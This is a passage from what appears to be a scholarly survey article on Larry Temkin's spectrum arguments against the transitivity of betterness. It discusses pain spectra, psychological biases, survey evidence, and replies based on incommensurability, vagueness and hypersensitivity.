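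This method always gives a transitive ranking, because it assigns every notch a sum of money, so getting one is no evidence that the right ranking is transitive. Someone who holds the Essentially Comparative View will say that the method only shows how each notch compares with notch 0. Voorhoeve and Binmore recommend a more informative check: repeating the exercise from another baseline, such as notch 1,000, to see whether the rankings agree. If they disagree, Alice should ask which judgements she trusts more and keep revising until her ranking is consistent, but this assumes that there is a consistent ranking to find.

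### From money to pain

Voorhoeve (2008), in *Heuristics and Biases in a Purported Counter-Example*, extends the diagnosis to the pain spectrum and adds research on how people evaluate painful episodes. People give an episode's duration surprisingly little weight when nothing draws attention to it. Kahneman and colleagues (1993), in *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, describe an experiment in which people judged someone else's discomfort from ratings made every five minutes. The judgements depended heavily on the discomfort's intensity and whether it was rising or falling. The paper also reports that people's evaluations break the rule that adding pain to the end of an episode can only make it worse.

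Together, the two findings would explain the cycle. Neighbouring pains clearly differ only in duration, so people give duration too much weight and intensity too little. When people compare e1 with ez, the enormous difference in intensity takes up most of their attention, so they give duration too little weight.

It is less clear how well the research on duration fits Temkin's case. Before his audiences choose between torture and an extra mosquito bite, Temkin asks them to bear in mind that the two lives might be very long. This directs their attention to duration, but it may not help them grasp what trillions of years would be like.

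Any error in our judgements about neighbouring pains would also have to be large. Suppose again that each step cuts the intensity by a tenth and doubles the duration, and let badness be duration multiplied by some power of intensity. The longer pain is then worse at every step unless the power is above about 6.6. With a power of 7, every step down the spectrum is an improvement and ez is better than e1, but a pain twice as intense as another of the same duration is 128 times as bad. Some people may accept this about torture, though it goes far beyond correcting a slight bias. Correcting the preference for ez over e1 instead would require at least as large a change, since if badness is intensity times duration, people with that preference are ignoring a difference of more than a hundred billion to one.

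### Could the spectrum fit into a lifetime?

Temkin replies that anyone who blames the shortcut must reject at least one judgement about neighbouring cases, and he finds this deeply implausible. Voorhoeve quotes Temkin asking whether he would, given a real choice, choose a pain of −596 for four years over a pain of −597 for two.

Voorhoeve answers that a series with such steps would be far too long. If the pain eases by one unit and lasts twice as long at each step, its duration exceeds the age of the universe by the thirty-third step, when the pain has eased only from −597 to −564. Voorhoeve would allow only episodes not much longer than a normal life, citing David Lewis's view that a person survives only while enough memories, beliefs and aims connect one stage of life with another. On this view, someone who changed as people do and lived as long as Methuselah would not be the same person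 throughout, so self-interest could not extend over the whole period. We can imagine beings who change more slowly, but it is doubtful whether people can judge lives so different from their own.

This doesn't answer Temkin's question, because two years and four years both fit easily into a human life. Voorhoeve can agree with Temkin about that pair and doubt the judgement about a different one. In a series short enough to satisfy Temkin, the drops in intensity would have to be much larger, and people might well give one of them too little weight. Voorhoeve says the studies give reason to doubt at least one of the judgements about neighbours or the judgement about the two ends of the series, without showing which. He does not claim that any particular judgement about neighbours is false.

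That may be enough for a defender of transitivity, since people can know that a calculation contains a mistake before they find it. But they know this because they already know that the answers have to agree. Temkin doubts that judgements about betterness have to agree in the same way, and the psychological findings alone cannot show that he is wrong.

Temkin has also suggested that a much shorter spectrum might work. A man of 5 feet 2 inches is very short and a man of 6 feet 4 inches is very tall, yet only seven two-inch steps separate them. If seven small steps also led from torture to the discomfort of a mosquito bite, and the duration doubled at each step, the choice would be between one year of torture and 128 years of mosquito bites. Voorhoeve objects that Temkin gives no support for the analogy, and jokes that it shows only that one might get from torture by a short man to torture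 by a tall one in seven small steps.

The complaint is fair. If torture is a hundred times as intense as a mosquito bite, seven equal proportional steps would each cut the intensity by almost half, which is not a slight drop. Equal steps of about fourteen points would look small at the top of the scale, but the last would go from 15 to 1, and 64 years at 15 do not seem better than 128 years at 1. So Temkin can shorten the series only by making the steps larger, which weakens the judgements about neighbouring cases. Smaller steps restore those judgements but need durations that nobody can imagine, since even Nebel's shorter spectrum runs to millions of years.

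A spectrum with many people needs no long lives, but it does need enormous populations, and Voorhoeve shares Broome's distrust of intuitions about those.

### How many people share the judgements?

Drawing on thousands of people, Temkin estimates that over 95 per cent agree on each of his two questions, so at least 90 per cent must give both majority answers. At one lecture in Barcelona, all of the roughly forty people agreed about the neighbouring pains, and all but one agreed about the torture and the mosquito bites. But when his listeners compare neighbouring pains, they probably imagine pains lasting hours or years, so their answer is weak evidence about the far end of the spectrum.

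Voorhoeve objects that Temkin has no proper evidence that these judgements belong to common-sense morality. For the many-person case, he cites a survey by Cowell, Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010), *The Tyranny Puzzle in Welfare Economics*, which asked about two forms of "tyranny". In one, the worst-off have absolute priority over everyone else. In the other, the worst-off suffer for the sake of small benefits to many people who are well off. Rejecting both is close to holding both Standard Views, and Voorhoeve reports that only a minority of respondents rejected both.

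The survey's abstract, however, reports that a majority rejected both tyrannies. This is compatible with Voorhoeve's statement if a majority rejected each tyranny but fewer than half rejected the two together. If 60 per cent reject each, for example, as few as 20 per cent may reject both. If the abstract means that the same majority rejected both, the survey supports Temkin, and Voorhoeve has its result backwards. The questions also concerned gains and losses for people with incomes such as £10,000 and £50,000, rather than harms as extreme as torture or death.

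A later survey comes closer to Temkin's examples. Luptakova and Voorhoeve (2023) asked a representative sample of 389 people in the United Kingdom to choose between health programmes. One programme cured a fatal disease, and the other cured either paraplegia or a nail disease that causes minor discomfort. People first chose between programmes that would each cure 100 patients. Those who chose to cure the fatal disease then said how many cures of the lesser condition would be equally worth funding, or that no number would be enough.

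To the researchers' surprise, 44 per cent did not always give priority to the more severe condition when the numbers were equal. Among the rest, more than half fit Temkin's pattern, in which enough cases of paraplegia can outweigh the deaths but no number of nail cases can. A fifth of them allowed even the nail disease to outweigh the deaths if there were enough cases. People with Temkin's pattern therefore made up between 28 and 45 per cent of the whole sample, which is a substantial group but far less than 90 per cent.

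Even these people did not commit themselves to a cycle. The survey did not include comparisons of paraplegia with the nail disease, or with the many conditions in between. Respondents could consistently believe that enough serious harms can together outweigh a death but no number of minor ones can, with a boundary somewhere in between. They also said what a health system should fund, which need not match their view of which outcome is better.

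A 1996 study by Peter Ubel and colleagues, which Luptakova and Voorhoeve review, did ask about benefit. It asked 42 university students how many people they would have to cure of a lesser condition to produce the same benefit as saving ten lives. When the condition was a small cyst, 40.5 per cent answered that no number would be enough or that the number was infinite, compared with 4.8 per cent when it was a benign brain tumour that causes debilitating headaches. Luptakova and Voorhoeve criticise the question because someone might think it wrong to let ten people die even if doing so produced more benefit. But asking about benefit rather than about what it is right to do is an advantage for Temkin's purposes, since his claim is about which outcome is better. However, the sample was tiny, and the study did not test a whole spectrum either.

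None of these surveys tests the one-person pain spectrum. A proper test would ask people to compare every pair of neighbouring cases as well as the two ends, with intensities and durations they can understand. Near-universal agreement on such a test would confirm Temkin's estimate but would not show that the judgements are true, because a bias that most people share would produce the same result.

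## Can vagueness or incommensurability explain the cases?

A defender of transitivity can also agree with Temkin that ez is better than e1. It follows that somewhere in the pain spectrum a life is not better than the next one. The next life, whose pain is longer and slightly weaker, may be at least as good, though few people believe this about any particular pair. Alternatively, the two lives may be incommensurable, which means that neither is better and they are not equally good. Or it may be indeterminate which is better, because "better than" is vague and the pair is a borderline case.

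A small bonus helps to distinguish incommensurability from equality. If two jobs are equally good, adding $100 to one makes it better, but if they are incommensurable, the extra $100 may not make either job better than the other. With vagueness, one may still be better even though it is indeterminate which. For example, when one head has more hair and another has a more even covering, it can be indeterminate which is hairier even if one of them must be. Broome (2021), in *Incommensurateness is vagueness*, holds that apparent incommensurability is generally vagueness, though he calls his two general arguments for this inconclusive.

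### Two gaps in the ranking

Handfield (2014), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, tests the idea of incommensurability on a spectrum that avoids durations of trillions of years. It has twelve ordeals, each longer and a little less intense than the one before. They range from a month of excruciating torture through milder torture, food poisoning, bad flu, migraine, a sprained ankle and a bee sting to many years of a mosquito bite.

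Handfield imagines experimenters offering a subject, S, a series of swaps between ordeals. S usually prefers the shorter and more intense of two neighbouring ordeals, and he prefers the mosquito bite to the torture. But he won't swap the flu for the migraine, or the migraine for the flu, even for a small payment. He is equally reluctant at one other place in the list, say between mild torture and a year of food poisoning with a sprained ankle. If S can choose freely from the whole list, he hesitates between that year of food poisoning and the migraine, because nothing on the list is better than either.

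S follows a rule that the economist Michael Mandler calls status quo maintenance, which is to give up what he has only for something better. If S instead swapped whenever the new ordeal was not worse, he could swap the migraine for food poisoning, and then the food poisoning for the sprained ankle. But the ankle hurts for so much longer than the migraine that it is the worse ordeal, so two swaps that each looked harmless would leave him worse off. His rule prevents this even if he can't foresee later offers.

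Handfield thinks S is better placed than someone who accepts Temkin's whole cycle, for whom every ordeal on the list is worse than some other. Temkin points out that rational people don't always take the best option immediately available. If they did, nobody would give up smoking. Handfield replies that Temkin still needs a rule for choosing from the whole list. If the cycle gives no basis for choosing among the ordeals, picking the torture is as reasonable as picking anything else. S can rule out the torture because the mosquito bite is better. In his later paper on essentially comparative value, Handfield argues that such value supports either incommensurability or a failure of transitivity, and that incommensurability does less damage to the rest of value theory.

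### How large the gaps must be

S needs two gaps because transitivity rules out a single one. Suppose that ek and ek+1 are the only neighbours in the pain spectrum that do not compare as expected. Each of the other lives is better than the one after it, so ek+1 is at least as good as ez. Since ez is better than e1, and e1 is at least as good as ek, transitivity implies that ek+1 is better than ek. The two lives are therefore not incommensurable, and the defender must accept the reversal that the gap was supposed to avoid.

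Two gaps are consistent, but they have odd consequences for the lives between them. Suppose the gaps lie between e10 and e11 and between e20 and e21, and consider e15.

- If e15 were at least as good as ez, it would be better than e1 and so better than e10. But e11 is better than e15, so e11 would be better than e10, and there would be no gap there.
- If ez were better than e15, then e21 would be too, since e21 is at least as good as ez. But e15 is better than e20, so e21 would be better than e20, and the other gap would close.

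So e15 is incommensurable with ez and, by the same reasoning, with e1. Likewise, for S, a year of food poisoning with a sprained ankle is incommensurable with both a month of excruciating torture and the mosquito bite. If he had the food poisoning and someone offered him the mosquito bite instead, he would refuse.

Handfield and Rabinowicz (2018), in *Incommensurability and vagueness in spectrum arguments*, accept that such proposals formally block Temkin's argument, but argue that the incommensurability has to be "radical". In ordinary cases, an extra $100 may not settle the choice between two jobs, but an extra million dollars probably would. In Temkin's case, even the difference between two years of torture and an extra mosquito bite a month is too small to settle how either compares with e15.

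The gaps must also remain however long the later pain lasts. Suppose that e21 would be worse than e20 if it lasted a thousand times as long. Temkin could then lengthen e21, lengthen the lives after it to match, and repair any other gap in the same way, producing a new spectrum in which every life is better than the next. Wlodek Rabinowicz calls incommensurability that no such change can remove "persistent". In *Can Parfit's Appeal to Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument* (2022), he concedes that such incommensurability is highly atypical, but thinks it makes sense on the view that two things are incommensurable when people may reasonably prefer either.

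Handfield's own version partly avoids this requirement. He claims only that a mosquito bite for a certain number of years is better than a month of torture, and he doubts Temkin's stronger claim that this holds for virtually any duration. If Temkin lengthened the ordeals, the mosquito bite might last so long that Handfield could stop calling it better.

Spreading the gaps over more pairs can make the incommensurability less extreme. Suppose that one life is better than another if it comes at least five places later in the series, and that all other pairs are incommensurable. This ranking is transitive, ez is better than e1, and in a series of forty-five lives none is incommensurable with both ends. But the First Standard View fails for every neighbouring pair. If e1 is two years of torture, and each step cuts the intensity by a tenth and doubles the duration, then e6 is 64 years of pain at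 59 per cent of the original intensity, and it would be better than e1.

Parfit suggested gaps at every step in a parallel argument about populations, in which the quality of life falls slightly as the number of people grows. Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021), in *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, call this needlessly radical. Parfit's suggestion implies that if everyone in a population with excellent lives lost one second of pleasure, adding millions of people with lives almost as good could not make up for it.

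### How vagueness could hide a reversal

*Transitivity and Vagueness* (Mozaffar Qizilbash, 2005) and *Trading Quality for Quantity* (Christopher Knapp, 2007) appeal to vagueness instead. As Handfield explains their proposals, extra duration outweighs a small drop in intensity when two pains are of the same kind, but not when the drop crosses a barrier, such as the one between awful and non-awful pain. "Awful" is vague, so for pains in the middle of the spectrum it is indeterminate whether a step crosses the barrier, and therefore which of the two lives is better.

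Temkin replies to Knapp that two pains can both be borderline cases of "very intense" even though the difference between them is clearly small. On a scale from 1 to 600, it may be indeterminate whether pains of 300 and 301 are very intense, but they are certainly similar, and he thinks the First Standard View requires only that similarity.

Qizilbash and Knapp can reply by appealing to supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness. On this theory, a statement is true if it holds on every acceptable way of making its vague words precise, false if it holds on none, and indeterminate otherwise. The table below adapts a model by Hájek and Rabinowicz to a spectrum of four lives, where e4 corresponds to ez. Each row is one way of making "better" precise.

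| Place of the barrier | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Between e1 and e2 | e2, e3, e4, e1 |
| Between e2 and e3 | e3, e4, e1, e2 |
| Between e3 and e4 | e4, e1, e2, e3 |

Every ranking puts e4 above e1, so it is true that e4 is better than e1. Every ranking also puts one life below its successor, so it is true that there is a reversal somewhere. But each pair of neighbours is in the expected order in two of the three rankings, so it is not true of any particular pair that its order is reversed. With forty-five lives there would be forty-four rankings, and each pair of neighbours would be in the expected order in forty-three of them, or nearly 98 per cent.

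Thomas (2021), in *Are Spectrum Arguments Defused by Vagueness?*, uses this idea to explain why the judgements about neighbours are so convincing. Each judgement is true or nearly true, and people may find it hard to tell which. Relying on a few nearly true premises is usually safe, but a spectrum argument needs dozens, and the small departures from truth add up. A supervaluationist can therefore agree with Temkin that pains of 300 and 301 are similar, even though the barrier falls between them on some ways of making "better" precise.

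The simple model needs a correction, because one of its forty-four barriers lies between e1 and e2. In that ranking e2 is better than ez, so it isn't determinately true that the mild pain is better than four years of near-torture. A defender can restrict the barrier to the middle of the series, say the fifteen steps from e16 to e31. Then each of the first sixteen lives is determinately worse than each of the last fifteen. But only fifteen rankings remain, and each adjacent pair in the middle is in the expected order in fourteen of them, or about 93 per cent. Restricting the barrier to fewer steps makes the judgements about those pairs less nearly true.

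Lives inside the zone still don't compare determinately with either end. For example, e23 is better than e1 in seven rankings and worse in eight. Handfield and Rabinowicz count this "radical indeterminacy" as a drawback too. It seems acceptable at the torture end, since e23 is about eight million years of pain a tenth as intense as torture, and it is hard to say whether that is worse than two years of torture. It is harder to believe that e23 might be better than an extra mosquito bite a month.

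### Is the spectrum argument a sorites paradox?

Many people at first take Temkin's argument to be a sorites paradox, in which small, seemingly harmless steps lead from a clear case of a vague term to a clear non-case. For example, a thousand people stand in a row, each a millimetre shorter than the one before, from 2.5 metres down to 1.5. If a millimetre can never make the difference between tall and not tall, the last person is tall. People reject that conclusion and attribute it to the vagueness of "tall".

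Parfit and Rachels replied that the steps in a sorites are supposed to make no difference, whereas each step in a spectrum makes things better or worse. Thomas reconstructs a subtler objection from Temkin. The people in the row get shorter, so we would expect them to end up not being tall. But the lives in the pain spectrum seem to get worse at every step, yet end up not being worse than e1. This would be like a row in which each person is taller than the one before, yet the final person is not tall.

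Thomas answers with a spectrum argument that clearly fails because of vagueness. In it, one pleasure "outdoes" another if it is ecstatic for at least as long and has a greater total intensity over time. The spectrum starts with an ecstatic pleasure, and each later pleasure is slightly less intense and twice as long as the one before. If a slight drop in intensity never makes an ecstatic pleasure non-ecstatic, each pleasure outdoes the one before. "Outdoes" is transitive, so a barely noticeable pleasure at the end would outdo the ecstasy at the start. But it can't, because it is never ecstatic.

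The steps in this argument also make a difference and also seem to lead in the wrong direction, so the objections of Parfit, Rachels and Temkin would apply to it too. Yet the argument fails because "ecstatic" is vague. Thomas also finds that the number of rankings in which e1 is better does change gradually in the right direction along a spectrum. In the model with forty-four rankings, e1 is better than e2 in forty-three, better than e3 in forty-two, and so on, until it is better than ez in none.

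This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the form of Temkin's argument rules out vagueness, but, as Thomas acknowledges, it doesn't establish that "better" is vague in the way required. He mentions Miriam Schoenfield's argument that if moral facts are independent of what anyone thinks, moral vagueness would have to lie in the world and not merely in our words. Many philosophers find such vagueness hard to accept, but Thomas doubts this objection has much force because vague moral terms seem so common.

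### "Almost better"

Hájek and Rabinowicz favor reading such rankings as preferences people may reasonably have. Within limits, people can differ over how much weight to give intensity and duration. A is better than B if every permissible ranking has A above B, and the two are incommensurable if permissible rankings disagree. If nearly all permissible rankings have A above B, A is "almost better" than B.

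Unlike "better", "almost better" is not transitive. If two-thirds counts as nearly all, then in the table e1 is almost better than e2, e2 than e3, and e3 than e4, while e4 is simply better than e1. A stricter standard requires a longer series to produce a cycle. The cycle arises in the same way as in majority voting, or in Muñoz's example of three people who must share a snack.

Hájek and Rabinowicz show where such rankings could come from by imagining a series of larger and larger groups of people. The first group spends its life listening to Bach, the next to Strauss, the next to the saxophonist Kenny G and the last to the local army band. Three people agree that music turns into muzak somewhere in this series, and that no number of extra listeners makes up for that loss. But one thinks it happens at Strauss, another at Kenny G and the third at the army band. At each step, two of the three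 therefore see an improvement, though all three rank the first group above the last.

Their account explains why Temkin's audiences largely agree about neighbouring pains, which a plain appeal to incommensurability does not. People feel torn or disagree with one another when they compare Einstein's genius with Bach's, but nearly everyone picks the shorter of two neighbouring pains. It would be strange for everyone to make the same mistake if the two pains were merely incommensurable, whereas a shorter pain that is almost better makes the mistake small and easy to make.

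But this works only if some of the dissenting preferences are permissible. For at least two steps in the spectrum, it must be reasonable to prefer a slightly weaker pain however much longer it lasts. Someone who thinks such a preference is always unreasonable will say that the shorter pain is better at every step, and will face Temkin's cycle again.

### Hypersensitivity to small differences

The dissenting preferences have this extreme form because, as Hájek and Rabinowicz show, any transitive ranking that compares all the options and has the last one in the right place must contain a threshold. At the threshold, no increase in quantity makes up for a slight loss of quality. Pummer (2017) objects in *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity* that such a threshold makes betterness hypersensitive to tiny differences in intensity. He thinks treating the two pains as incommensurable makes the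 view only slightly less implausible.

However, Pummer argues that Temkin's own judgements imply hypersensitivity too. Some duration of pain as intense as torture would be worse than two years of torture, since three years would be. But Temkin thinks that no duration of hangnail pain would be worse than two years of torture. So somewhere between these intensities there are two barely different ones such that some duration of the stronger pain would be worse than two years of torture, but no duration of the weaker one would be. This argument doesn't use transitivity, because it compares every pain with the same two years of torture.

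Pummer accepts that Temkin's original argument isn't a sorites, but he thinks this one is. Even so, he doesn't assume that it must be solved the same way as a sorites about "tall". Nobody who understands "bald" denies that a head with one hair is bald, but many people who understand "worse" believe that enough hangnails would be worse than torture.

Temkin can reply, in line with the Essentially Comparative View, that small differences in intensity may matter more when pains are compared with torture than when neighbouring pains are compared with each other. Pummer finds it hard to believe that extra years can make up for a slight drop in intensity when two pains are compared with each other, but not when both are compared with a third. To him this looks like treating like cases differently. He concludes that the pain spectrum gives at most a weak reason to reject transitivity.

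Pummer's argument shows that giving up transitivity does not avoid hypersensitivity. But Temkin has to accept hypersensitivity only in comparisons with a distant case such as torture, where people's intuitions about slight differences are weak. The defenders discussed here also have to accept it between neighbouring cases, where the intuition against it is strongest.

Broome (2025), in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*, argues that neither vagueness nor incommensurability is needed to explain the cases. He again raises the Zeno objection, mainly against Parfit's argument about populations, where the quality of life might fall at every step without reaching the level of lives barely worth living. The limit depends on the starting population, so no fixed level of well-being has to be a threshold. Like Carlson, Broome recognises that a stronger premise would make the argument valid,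 but he thinks that premise is indefensible.

Someone who applies this to the forty-five lives and keeps the judgement about the first and last must still say that at least one life is not better than the next. Thomas, Hájek and Rabinowicz try to explain why that pair looks just like the others, which a precise ranking doesn't do. The approaches are compatible, since Broome doesn't claim that betterness is precise or complete.
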